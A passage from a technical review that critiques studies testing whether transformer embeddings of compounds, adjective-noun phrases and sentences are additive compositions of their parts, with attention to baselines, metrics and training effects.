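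The paper gives the measure's range as 0 to 1, which is correct for logarithms to base 2. But the corresponding function in SciPy, a widely used scientific software library, returns the square root of the divergence and uses natural logarithms by default, so its maximum is √(ln 2), or about 0.8326. Three different models and five composition functions score just below 0.8326, which would be a strange coincidence if the true maximum were 1. Nagar and colleagues mention a code submission, but the paper's record in the ACL Anthology links only to the PDF, so the formula remains an inference.

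If the inference is right, squaring a score and dividing it by ln 2 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to show you a cosine from the predictions or one from the random pairs. The rescaled score is the average information, in bits, that the cosine gives you about the toss. For the commercial models, it is 0.97 to 0.99 bits for vector addition and at least 0.99 bits for ridge regression. Even a function with perfect predictions could not do noticeably better by this measure.

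The second word alone gives a divergence of 0.75 to 0.82 bits. The embedding of "store" is much closer to that of "bookstore" than "hamstring" is to "turtleneck", and this requires no composition. Separation from random pairs is therefore weak evidence of composition, and Nagar and colleagues describe the baseline as a sanity check. They also list their reliance on cosine and this divergence among the study's limitations.

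### How close addition comes to ridge regression

Cosines have more room to differ. Over the three commercial models, the average cosine is 0.772 for addition and 0.868 for ridge regression. Nagar and colleagues point out that the average for addition is 89 per cent of the average for ridge regression. The second word alone averages 0.666, which is 77 per cent of the ridge regression average. Adding the first word raises the cosine by 0.106, and replacing addition with ridge regression raises it by a similar amount, 0.096.

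The squared cosine between a predicted embedding and the real one is the share of the real embedding's squared length that the prediction accounts for when optimally scaled. A cosine of 0.772 therefore leaves about 40 per cent unaccounted for, and 0.868 leaves about 25 per cent. Results differ widely between models, which the average does not show.

| Squared length left over | Google | Mistral | OpenAI |
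|---|---|---|---|
| Second word alone | 44% | 42% | 76% |
| Vector addition | 27% | 27% | 63% |
| Ridge regression | 15% | 16% | 41% |

Addition leaves 1.5 to 1.8 times as much of the compound's embedding unexplained as ridge regression does. "Almost as well" understates that gap, especially for OpenAI's model, where most of the compound's embedding does not lie in the direction of the sum.

Some of the gap may come from ridge regression's constant term, which supplies what all the embeddings share, rather than from better composition. The paper plots the cosines of the random pairs but does not report their averages, so readers cannot convert the scores into variance explained.

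The other possible source of the gap is overfitting, because Nagar and colleagues state a split between training and test data only for the neural network. If they scored the regression on the compounds they had fitted it to, its scores could be substantially inflated. Without a penalty, a regression with 1,536 inputs would explain up to 17 per cent of the variance of pure noise in 8,956 examples. The limit is 23 per cent with the 2,048 inputs from Mistral's model and 69 per cent with the 6,144 from OpenAI's. The penalty reduces these figures by an unknown amount. The largest gain over addition is in OpenAI's model (0.158, against 0.070 and 0.060 for the others), as overfitting would produce, but that model also has the lowest score for addition and so the most room to improve.

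In LADEC, the median number of compounds that share a first word is 8, and the median for second words is 9. Even a randomly chosen test set would therefore consist mostly of new pairings of words from the training set, and some of the regression's success could come from learning a separate contribution for each word.

The comparison with the neural network has the same problem. Nagar and colleagues were surprised that a linear function scored higher than a non-linear one, 0.914 to 0.854 on Mistral's embeddings. If only the network was tested on unseen compounds, its test was harder. Its narrow layer of 128 units also handicapped it. The result is weak evidence about whether the embeddings contain interactions, and Nagar and colleagues acknowledge that their linear functions may oversimplify non-linear ones.

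The sum may leave out the relation between the two words. A kitchen chair is a chair in a kitchen, and a farm horse is a horse on a farm, so the two compounds share a relation but no words. Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux (2024), in *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?*, found that transformers represent this relation better when they process the two nouns together than separately. A composition function that starts from separate embeddings lacks whatever the joint processing adds. The part of the compound's embedding that the sum misses could also come from less interesting sources, such as how the tokenizer splits the compound.

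### BERT's high cosines

Vector addition scores a cosine of 0.891 on BERT's embeddings of compounds, higher than on any of the commercial models, so BERT would be the most compositional model in the study by cosine alone. But random pairs of compounds also have high cosines in BERT, so its divergence is only 0.289, or 0.12 bits.

Nagar and colleagues rightly rely on the separation here rather than the raw cosine. BERT is also the only model in their main table whose divergences are well below the maximum, so only its results can be used to rank the composition functions. Ridge regression clearly beats addition on BERT, at 0.36 bits against 0.12, though some of this gain could again come from the constant term.

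BERT's poor result applies only to the vector at its opening token. The commercial models are built to compare texts, so a version of BERT trained for that purpose would have made a fairer comparison. Nagar and colleagues list the lack of further training for BERT as a limitation.

### Adjective-noun phrases

On the 25-by-25 grid, vector addition scored higher than it had on compounds for all three commercial models.

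| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, compounds | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Cosine, adjective-noun grid | 0.921 | 0.893 | 0.703 | 0.838 |
| Divergence, adjective-noun grid | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.779 | 0.542 |
| Squared length left over, grid | 15% | 20% | 51% | 30% |

Phrases like "red ball" may be more regular than compounds, which would explain the improvement. Tokenization could be a simpler explanation. "Red ball" normally contains the same tokens as "red" and "ball", whereas a tokenizer may treat "hotdog" as a single token or split it somewhere other than between "hot" and "dog". Testing "book store" alongside "bookstore" would help separate the two explanations.

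For BERT, the cosine fell and the divergence rose, another sign that its raw cosines are a poor guide.

Nagar and colleagues chose addition for the grid because it needs no fitting and had performed nearly as well as ridge regression on compounds. Their evidence that ridge regression is the best function therefore does not extend to adjective-noun phrases. They applied ridge regression to Mistral's embeddings of the grid only to draw two-dimensional maps of the predictions. In these maps, phrases containing a word like "watermelon" form a tight cluster, and several phrases lie between their adjective and noun. They took this as a sign that ridge regression composes meanings. But the regression predicts every phrase as an adjective term plus a noun term, so its predictions would be arranged regularly even if the real embeddings were not. A map of the real embeddings would be more informative.

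They also compared the sum of "red" and "ball" with paraphrases. For 12 colours and 25 nouns, they measured how close each of the following came to the embedding of the phrase itself. With "red ball" as the example, the order for Google's and Mistral's models, from closest to farthest, was roughly:

1. "red-colored ball"
2. the sum of "red" and "ball"
3. "ball is red-colored" and "color of ball is red"
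4. "red" alone and "ball" alone
5. "color of door is green"

For OpenAI's model, the sum no longer clearly outperformed the two longer paraphrases. Nagar and colleagues concluded that the sum represents "red ball" almost as well as "red-colored ball" does.

The order is sensible, and a method that beats a sentence with the same meaning has captured something. But the longer paraphrases are weak baselines, because they differ from "red ball" in length and grammar as well as wording. The comparison also lacks the most useful baselines, sums with one wrong word. If "maroon" plus "ball" came almost as close to "red ball" as "red" plus "ball" did, the sum would be capturing the noun and the general idea of a colour. Comparing the sum with either word's embedding alone is a weaker test, because adding two embeddings reinforces what all embeddings have in common.

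Another analysis of the grid suggests that plain addition falls short because words differ in how strongly they influence a phrase's embedding. Nagar and colleagues checked whether each phrase's embedding was closer to the adjective's or the noun's, and found that neither was consistently closer. In Mistral's model, the most dominant adjectives were "beige", "maroon" and "magenta", and the least dominant were "brown", "green" and "black". The most dominant nouns were "watermelon" and "papaya", and the least dominant were "tree", "phone" and "dog". The order differed between models.

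Nagar and colleagues attribute dominance to how rich or vivid a word's meaning is. The dominant words also look rarer than the others, so frequency could be the cause. If "magenta tree" needs more of the adjective and "brown watermelon" more of the noun, no fixed pair of weights can be right for both. A shared linear map can handle both without any interaction between the words, by giving "magenta" a longer output vector than "brown". This may explain some of ridge regression's advantage on compounds, although Nagar and colleagues did not test it.

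### Architecture or training

The argument that compositionality comes from the architecture rests on the invented compounds. No model can have learned an embedding for "zoodough" from its use, so if composition depended on having seen the compound, the predictions should get worse. Only the neural network's did. These are the cosines for Mistral's model:

| Function | Real compounds | Invented compounds |
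|---|---|---|
| Vector addition | 0.854 | 0.862 |
| Weighted addition | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| Small neural network | 0.854 | 0.827 |
| Ridge regression | 0.914 | 0.925 |

Nagar and colleagues report that the other embedding models gave very similar results. In BERT, addition rose from 0.891 to 0.919.

These results are good evidence that a compound does not need to appear in a model's training data for its embedding to be close to the sum. If models had stored a special meaning for a large share of real compounds, as they might for "honeymoon", invented compounds should be much more predictable than real ones, but the difference for addition is only 0.008.

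This does not show that the architecture is responsible. The compound is new, but "zoo" and "dough" are not, and training set all the weights that turn them into an embedding. One would hope a network could learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require testing a network of the same design with random weights. Its results would need to be compared with those for shuffled pairs, because even an untrained BERT can produce very high cosines. Nagar and colleagues did not test an untrained network.

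Nagar and colleagues fitted new weights for weighted addition and dilation on the invented compounds, and they may well have done the same for ridge regression. If so, the ridge score of 0.925 on invented compounds shows that a linear map can fit them, but not that the map for real compounds works on them.

Other parts of the paper are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that architecture, not training, is responsible. To explain BERT's poor results, Nagar and colleagues point to its training task of predicting hidden words, its smaller amount of training text, its smaller size, its architecture and its tokenizer. They also suggest training future models in ways that encourage linear composition, and they list as a limitation that they did not study the effect of training data.

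The results for the additional models do not settle the question either. On the adjective-noun grid, addition had a divergence of 0.810 for CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and 0.770 for OpenAI's smaller text embedding model. It had a divergence of 0.555 for FastText, an older method that builds word vectors from fragments of words and is not a transformer. CLIP did better than OpenAI's large embedding model, which had a divergence of 0.779. CLIP and BERT are both transformers and lie at opposite ends of the range, so a transformer architecture is clearly not enough for addition to work well. But the two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

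### Human ratings of transparency

LADEC's human ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on the embeddings. Gagné and colleagues asked 1,772 native English speakers to rate, using a slider, how predictable each compound's meaning is from its parts and how much of its meaning each part keeps. Participants rated "seashell" and "bookstore" as highly predictable, and "butterfly" and "hamstring" as hardly predictable. If a sum of word embeddings captures composition, it should be closer to the compound's real embedding when the compound's meaning is predictable than when it isn't.

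The table shows the correlations Nagar and colleagues found between each model's score for a compound and that compound's ratings. The last row uses an older set of ratings, which covers 457 of LADEC's compounds.

| Rating | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the compound | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Meaning kept by first word | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
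| Meaning kept by second word | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Transparency, older ratings | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.26 | −0.05 |

Nagar and colleagues call the correlations moderate and conclude that the commercial models behave consistently with human judgements. The correlations are in the expected direction, but one of 0.28 corresponds to only 8 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and one of 0.22 to 5 per cent. Unreliable ratings don't explain this, because when Gagné and colleagues split their participants into two halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at between 0.84 and 0.91. An embedding can be close to the sum of its parts for a compound that people find opaque, or far from that sum for one they find transparent.

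For all three commercial models, the correlation is higher for the second word's rating than for the first's. Nagar and colleagues connect this with the second word usually being the head of an English compound, the word that names the kind of thing. They note that people also rate the second word as keeping more of its meaning. Although the second word's ratings are higher on average, Gagné and colleagues found that the first word's rating better predicts how people rate the whole compound, with a correlation of 0.80 against 0.65. People and embedding models seem to differ on this point.

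The wrong splits could also explain part of the pattern. Participants rated 184 of them, such as graves + tone for "gravestone". The false second words averaged 11.8 out of 100, compared with 71.0 for real ones. These entries are only 2 per cent of the rated items, but the gap between them and the rest accounts for 22 per cent of the variance in second-word ratings. For first words, where a wrong split often still gives a related word, the gap accounts for less than 1 per cent. The sum of "graves" and "tone" is probably also a poor match for "gravestone", which would raise the correlation for second words for reasons unrelated to transparency.

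A separate set of ratings in the same tables fits this explanation. Kim, Yap and Goh asked people how closely each word is related to the compound, and with these ratings the second word's advantage over the first shrinks from 0.27 to 0.08 for Google's model and from 0.13 to 0.01 for OpenAI's. But they asked a different question, so this is not a clean test. It would be easy to repeat the analysis without the wrong splits, because LADEC marks them.

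BERT's scores correlate more strongly with other properties of the words than with transparency, especially the frequency of the second word (0.15) and the concreteness of the compound (−0.15). Other research suggests that BERT does contain information about transparency. Joshi (2025), in *The aftermath of compounds*, found that BERT's embeddings captured compositional meaning better than GloVe's fixed word vectors when judged against human ratings. Nagar and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Buijtelaar and Pezzelle in which BERT's measures resembled human intuitions, especially when the compounds appeared in enough context. The negative correlation with transparency may therefore come more from using the opening token's vector and presenting each word on its own than from a lack of information in BERT.

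## Prediction studies with shuffled controls, layers and training stages

The tests on commercial models did not compare their results with those from deliberately mismatched parts and wholes or from an untrained network. Guo and colleagues made both comparisons. They predicted embeddings by adding vectors and compared the results with those from 100 random shufflings. They then repeated the test on separate layers of a network and on copies of BERT saved at different points in training. The parts in their tests are concepts mentioned in a sentence, so the results bear only indirectly on adjectives and nouns.

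### Predicting sentences from concepts

The sentences are requests to a virtual assistant. A request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark has the labels "genre", "theatre name" and "location". A request for a horror film would also have the label "genre", so the labels do not record which words a sentence contains.

Guo and colleagues first used canonical correlation analysis to check whether the labels and the embeddings are linearly related. This method assigns a weight to each of the 47 concepts and to each number in the embedding, which gives every sentence two scores, one from its concepts and one from its embedding. The weights are set to make the two scores correlate as strongly as possible across the 2,458 sentences. The method then repeats this to find further pairs of scores that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

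The method fits so many weights that it finds correlations even in noise. For embeddings of 384 numbers, random data of this size would give a first correlation of about 0.5. Guo and colleagues therefore compared the real correlations with those for shuffled labels, and the real ones were higher (p < 0.01). They skipped this step for Llama 2, a text generator from Meta, because with 4,096 numbers per embedding and only 2,458 sentences, the method would find a perfect correlation in shuffled data too.

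The second step is the leave-one-out test, which adds concept vectors to predict the average embedding for one of the 90 concept combinations. Each average covers about 27 sentences.

| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Gap closed | Right one in top five | Top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 56% | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 56% | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 65% | 52% | 5% |

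SBERT here is a small embedding model with six layers, and the OpenAI model is text-embedding-3-small. "Gap closed" is the increase in cosine from shuffled to real labels, as a fraction of the largest possible increase: (real − shuffled)/(1 − shuffled).

All three models clearly beat the shuffled control, but their ranking depends on the measure. Llama 2 has the highest cosine and the lowest top-five success rate. Its raw cosine gain over the control is the smallest (0.12, against 0.28 and 0.29), and Guo and colleagues describe it as less substantial. However, Llama 2's shuffled cosine is already 0.815, and its gain covers a larger share of the remaining distance to the maximum of 1 than the other two models' gains do.

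Guo and colleagues also split 278 words into a root and suffixes, such as weight + y + ly for "weightily", and predicted each word's word2vec vector in the same way. The average cosine was 0.44, higher than in any shuffle but low enough for them to conclude that the sum is missing much of the information.

### Layer by layer

Guo and colleagues repeated the prediction on the vectors from each SBERT layer, always averaging over tokens. The share of the gap closed rises from 49 per cent at layer 0 to 66 per cent at layer 5, then falls to 56 per cent at layer 6, the last layer. The top-five success rate peaks at 66 per cent at layer 4.

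The raw cosine exaggerates the fall at the last layer. It drops from 0.941 to 0.776, but the shuffled cosine drops further, from 0.827 to 0.487. Contrastive training spreads apart the vectors that the last layer produces, so all cosines should be lower there. Guo and colleagues suggest that the upper layers specialise in the training task, which may explain the smaller fall that remains after allowing for this.

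Layer 0 is the most informative row in their table. At this layer the network has only looked up a vector for each token and added position information. No token has affected any other, so the average is essentially a bag of words. It puts the right combination in the top five 59 per cent of the time, as often as the finished embedding does.

Layer 0 also shows why a failure in this test is hard to interpret. Its vectors are sums over tokens almost by construction, yet the concept vectors close only half of the gap. The network has not yet combined the words at this layer, so the other half cannot come from non-linear composition. It must come from the labels, which record that a sentence names a cinema but not which one or in what words. Guo and colleagues describe the errors of their sums as a sign of non-linear structure, although they also list missing or badly defined concepts as possible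 causes. The layer 0 result suggests that the labels account for much of the error at every layer.

### BERT before and after training

The training-stage results come from MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models whose developers saved copies during training. Guo and colleagues used the vector at the first token.

| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Gap closed | Right one in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
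| 0 | 0.9884 | 0.9882 | 2% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.8787 | 0.7722 | 47% | 55% |
| 40,000 | 0.8773 | 0.7724 | 46% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.9201 | 0.8323 | 52% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9545 | 0.9149 | 47% | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.9538 | 0.9094 | 49% | 48% |

Guo and colleagues conclude from the two cosines in the first row that the untrained embeddings lack differentiation and do not capture conceptual relationships. They attribute the high cosine to the model's initialisation and say that additive generalisation emerges from training.

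The last column is hard to reconcile with the reading that the untrained embeddings do not distinguish between the combinations. With the untrained network, the sums rank the right combination in the top five 44 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent with shuffled labels. After two million training steps the figure is 48 per cent, a difference of three or four combinations out of 90.

An alternative explanation is that a random network preserves information about which words a sentence contains, and combines it almost additively. The opening token starts with the same vector in every sentence. Because BERT's weights start as small random numbers, attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens, and each layer adds roughly the average of their vectors multiplied by a random matrix. The result would be a large constant plus a small component that depends on the words. The non-linear steps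 would barely distort this component, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a small range. Sentences that name a cinema share words such as "playing" and "theatre", so concept vectors could reflect this component even if the network encodes nothing about meaning.

Earlier work on random networks makes this plausible. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reports that an untrained recurrent network did very well on tests of what a sentence vector contains, and *No Training Required* (2019) found that random encoders preserve some information about word order. However, the recurrent network used trained word vectors. An untrained BERT's word vectors are also random, so those for "film" and "movie" are no more alike than those for any other two words. BERT's success without training must come from tokens that recur across sentences, or from superficial features such as length.

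The sums can pick out the right combination even when their cosines are no better than with shuffled labels, because ranking depends only on which candidate is nearest, however small the margin. If the squared distance from each prediction is 98 to the right embedding and 100 to every wrong one, the ranking is perfect, although the squared distances differ by only 2 per cent. In the untrained BERT, the concepts seem to account for very little of the variation among the averages, but enough to separate many of them.

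Training changes how much the concepts account for, with the gap closed rising from 2 to 47 per cent in the first 20,000 steps. This is strong evidence for part of Guo and colleagues' interpretation. Other studies found a similar contrast between whether information is present and how prominent it is. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probes on random networks are surprisingly accurate, but the number of bits needed to transmit the labels differs greatly between trained and random networks. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) found that a probe for parts of speech needed more dimensions in an untrained BERT than in a trained one.

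The evidence for steady improvement after that is weak. Guo and colleagues point to the rising cosine and the falling squared error, but the shuffled cosine also rises over the same period, from 0.772 to 0.909, and squared error depends on the scale of the vectors. The error was 29 before training, 65 at 20,000 steps and 21 at the end. Neither the gap closed nor the success rate shows a clear trend after the first 1 per cent of training. With 90 combinations, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so most of the variation in the last column could be chance.

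To test how much the untrained network contributes, one could give every token a random vector, average these vectors for each sentence without using a network, and run the same prediction. If the success rate were again around 44 per cent, the untrained network would be contributing no more than averaging random word vectors does.

### Phrases and their two halves

Liu and Neubig had used a different control three years earlier, comparing each prediction's distance from the right phrase with its distance from a random phrase. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, because they studied BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, none of which had the contrastive training that embedding models receive. But they did compute their predictions from the vectors of the parts themselves, as a composition function should.

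Their phrases come from newspaper articles and other texts with marked-up grammar. The markup divides each phrase into two parts, which can be several words long. One phrase consists of "in" and "american romance", and many are whole sentences divided into a subject and everything else. Among the 20 most common patterns, the closest to "red ball" is an adjective with a plural noun, as in "recent years". It accounts for 9,477 of the 823,000 phrases, or about 1 per cent.

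The table gives the ratio of the two distances, so lower is better and 1 is no better than chance. The first four columns use the average of the token vectors.

| Prediction | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-2 | DeBERTa, opening token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector addition | 0.387 | 0.450 | 0.447 | 0.501 | 0.758 |
| First part alone | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.466 |
| Second part alone | 0.217 | 0.243 | 0.320 | 0.423 | 0.709 |
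| Weighted addition | 0.233 | 0.247 | 0.314 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Weighted addition plus a constant | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.304 | 0.348 | 0.937 |
| Small neural network | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.295 | 0.355 | 0.586 |

Liu and Neubig chose weighted addition plus a constant as the best probe. It had the highest raw cosine in all seven cases for which they published one. After the correction for anisotropy it is best in only three of the columns here, and in none of the results for opening tokens. (They also list ratios for GPT-2's last token, but these are identical to BERT's for the opening token, so one set is probably a copying error.)

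The last column contains the clearest example of a misleading cosine in these studies. On DeBERTa's opening token, the chosen probe reached a cosine of 0.9997, the highest of the six, but its ratio of 0.937 means its predictions were almost as close to random phrases as to the right ones. The constant had apparently captured the direction that all of the model's vectors share.

In the other columns, the second part alone does nearly as well as the best probe, and much better than vector addition. This is probably because the second part often contains most of the phrase's words, so its average is already close to the average for the whole phrase. That would also explain why longer phrases were easier to predict from averaged vectors (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 between length and fit for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa). The result is little evidence about phrases like "red ball", where each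 part has one word.

Liu and Neubig then tested whether the probe fits best on phrases that people judge compositional. They collected idioms and matched each with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical structure and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). The three highest rank correlations between these ratings and the probe's cosine similarity were 0.19 for RoBERTa's opening token, 0.14 for RoBERTa's average embedding and 0.13 for BERT's average embedding. The other five correlations were between −0.05 and 0.02.

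The annotators also rated how much each part contributes to a phrase's meaning. The part they rated higher was closer to the phrase's vector in only 44 to 53 per cent of cases, no better than chance. For example, people thought "noble gas" was closer to "gas", while RoBERTa's vector was closer to "noble". A good fit in these models therefore hardly indicated whether a phrase means what its parts suggest.

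### Text encoders trained with images

CLIP and SigLIP 2 each consist of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together to match pictures with captions. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested the text encoders on 5,000 pairs of an object and a background, such as "bird" and "swamp". They encoded "a photo of a bird", "a photo of a swamp" and "a photo of a bird, swamp", and compared the third vector with the sum of the first two.

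The cosines ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, compared with 0.79 for BERT. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that these text encoders behave much like a bag of words, and suggest that training with captions rewards detecting keywords over phrase structure.

They did not include a shuffled control, but its result can be roughly estimated from the similarity they report between the two single-word prompts. If the average cosine between those prompts is c, and an unrelated prompt also has cosine c with each of them, its cosine with their sum is 2c/√(2 + 2c).

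| Text encoder | Cosine of the two words | Cosine of sum and joint prompt | Estimate for an unrelated prompt | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 69% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 54% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 63% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 70% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 24% |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 24% |

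On this estimate, four of the five encoders are still much more additive than BERT, but the larger SigLIP 2 model is not. The comparison for those four is also not quite fair, because BERT received bare words while they received prompts that all begin with "a photo of a". These shared words may make the sum look better.

The prompts are also an easy case for addition because they list two nouns, as in "a bird, swamp", and neither noun modifies the other. An encoder's embedding of such a list could equal the sum of the two nouns' embeddings even if its embedding of "stone lion" were not the sum of those for "stone" and "lion".

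### Measuring the interaction directly

None of these scores isolates the interaction. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated it in *Everyone Was Right*, but for words in grammatical classes instead of adjectives with nouns. They asked whether "walk" as a verb is simply "walk" plus whatever all verbs share.

They took 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs in a collection of 41,095 sentences, and averaged each word's internal vectors separately for its noun and verb uses. They divided the resulting two-column table as one would a grid of adjectives and nouns, into an overall average, an effect for each word, an effect for each class, and the interaction. Because each average comes from a limited number of sentences, random noise would look like interaction. To remove this noise, they split the sentences into two halves and counted only what the halves had in common.

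They did this for six text generators with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and again for 49 nouns used as subjects and as objects. These are the shares at the last layer:

| | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% |
| Subject or object | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% |

A sum of a word vector and a class vector could thus explain at least three quarters of the variance in the first table and over 90 per cent in the second, but most of that would come from the words alone. For nouns and verbs, the interaction is larger than the class effect, so most of what changes when a word becomes a verb is particular to that word. An additive model could easily score high despite this, because the word effect is much larger than either the class effect or the interaction.

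The interaction was below 1 per cent at layer 0 and grew through the layers, as one would expect if the network starts with one vector per token and then adjusts it to the context.

Some of the interaction could come from the network rather than from English. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages. Networks with non-linear units developed an interaction even when the language was purely additive. It was clearly above zero in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. But its median was only about 0.6 per cent in the widest networks, so it is unlikely to explain the 10 to 24 per cent for nouns and verbs.

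These percentages do not carry over to phrases like "red ball". Turning "walk" from a noun into a verb often changes its sense, a bigger change than putting "red" before a different noun. The vectors also represent single words within sentences, whereas an embedding represents a whole text. The method would transfer easily, since any complete grid of adjective-noun embeddings can be divided in the same way.

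### Whole sentences as sums

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, come closest to such a division for current embedding models. They filled the template "the … will … the …" with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs, giving sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They then fitted a model that learns one vector for each word and, in effect, one matrix for each position. The model multiplies each word's vector by the matrix for its position, and its prediction is the sum of the three products plus a constant.

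This model cannot represent interactions between the words, and it is stricter than the free additive model because "actor" has the same vector whether it is the subject or the object. It still explained over 90 per cent of the variance in the embeddings from ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It explained over 60 per cent for three text generators, whose vectors were taken at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the text generators scored lower because that vector had not been trained to represent the sentence.

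They also checked the parallelogram pattern that additivity implies. In ModernBERT, replacing one subject with another shifted the embedding in much the same direction whatever the rest of the sentence was, and the average cosine between the shifts was 0.89. In another experiment, they left some words out of one position during fitting, and the model still predicted them there. This is harder than predicting a new combination because, for example, the vector for "actor" as an object must come from its use as a subject.

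A sum of the word meanings loses little in these sentences, because an actor is the same kind of thing whether he sees a chef or a linguist. A template in which the words change each other's meaning, as "stone" changes "lion" in "stone lion", would be a more demanding test.

Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They divided sentences into propositions, short statements that each cover part of the content, and found the weighted sum of the propositions' embeddings closest to each sentence's embedding. The part left over was 0.94 for MiniLM, the model that Guo and colleagues call SBERT, and 0.9999 for Qwen3-Embedding. By this measure, the propositions would account for almost none of the sentence's embedding.

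These numbers are hard to reconcile with the raw cosines of about 0.7 that Li and colleagues also report between sentences and propositions. If a sentence has a cosine of 0.68 with one of its propositions, the best fit using that proposition leaves a residual of at most √(1 − 0.68²), or 0.73, times the length of the sentence vector. The larger figures probably come from vectors after whitening, which rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. In a pilot with only 48 sentences, Li and colleagues had fitted the whitening to the sentences they were testing. They later found that this made each held-out sentence almost perpendicular to the others, so they retracted the pilot's regression results but kept the result about sums.

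### Agreement between designs, disagreement between metrics

For trained models, sums of the correct parts predict embeddings better than mismatched parts do in nearly every comparison with a usable baseline. The margin depends heavily on the parts. The score is highest for the template sentences, where the three words determine the whole text, and lower for Guo and colleagues' concepts, which leave most of the wording unspecified. Differences in score between these studies therefore reflect the choice of parts more than the models.

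The measures' results differ most when a model's vectors are nearly all alike. Raw cosine favoured untrained BERT and the nearly useless probe on DeBERTa, and untrained BERT scored almost as high as trained BERT on ranking. Variance explained and the gap closed are better guides to whether composition is close to linear, although neither isolates the interaction as Houghton and colleagues did.

None of these studies fits a shared linear map to the embeddings of adjectives and nouns and tests it on new words. Liu and Neubig, like Zaazou and Thomas, start from the vectors of the parts, but their additive functions have at most two weights and a constant. Guo et al. and Zhang and McCoy learn new vectors for the parts instead of using their existing embeddings. The newest embedding models the studies cover, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding, date from 2025, so 2026 models such as Google's Gemini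 Embedding 2 are not included.

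## Tests by kind of adjective, human judgement and inference

Paraphrases, similarity ratings and judgements about what follows from a phrase can show whether embeddings that are easy to predict also represent meaning accurately. The commercial models' weak correlations with transparency ratings suggested that closeness to a sum of word vectors is a poor guide to meaning. None of the studies below fits a linear composition function and tests meaning on the same phrases. However, they find cases where embeddings misrepresent meaning, and some of their tests distinguish meanings that a sum of word vectors can express from those it cannot.

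### Paraphrases by type of modifier

Mohr and colleagues use a definition of compositionality in which both the composition function and its largest error, ε, can differ between types of modifier. They argue that ε should rise from intersective phrases through subsective, relational and modal ones to privative ones, because embedding models tend to place a phrase close to its noun. This is appropriate for "red car", which is a car, but misleading for "toy gun", which is not a gun.

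The five types follow Carvalho and colleagues' 2025 work on Montague semantics, a tradition in linguistics that treats meanings as mathematical functions. On this view, each type of modifier performs a different operation on the noun's meaning, but an embedding model must represent all the results in one space and compare them with one similarity score. Mohr and colleagues cite the 2025 work as evidence that current encoders still handle these distinctions poorly.

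They test whether an encoder can find the right paraphrase of a phrase among 4,000 candidates, but they don't estimate ε for any model. A language model wrote half of the paraphrases, and these share only the noun with the original phrase. Simple rules produced the other half from the first, for example by replacing the noun with a broader term.

The encoder was a standard sentence embedding model that Mohr and colleagues trained further on 3.3 million pairs from the dictionaries WordNet and Wiktionary. Each pair matched a term with a synonym or a definition. In some versions they added hard negatives, which are altered definitions that the encoder should place far from the term. The table shows how often the right paraphrase ranked first.

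| Type | Phrases | Before further training | Synonyms and definitions | With hard negatives too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | 900 | 33.2% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Subsective | 800 | 22.9% | 27.5% | 27.9% |
| Relational | 700 | 35.6% | 27.1% | 19.4% |
| Modal | 800 | 19.4% | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| Privative | 800 | 6.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% |

(The version without hard negatives also averaged the last four layers instead of using only the last, so the two trained versions differ in more than their training data.)

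Training raised scores for intersective and subsective phrases and sharply lowered them for relational ones. According to the paper's abstract, training also degrades intensional types, but the modal and privative scores barely changed, and their largest change was an increase of 1.2 percentage points. Mohr and colleagues attribute the pattern to what a model can learn from dictionaries. A pair of synonyms shows that two expressions refer to the same things, but not how "electric" relates to "car".

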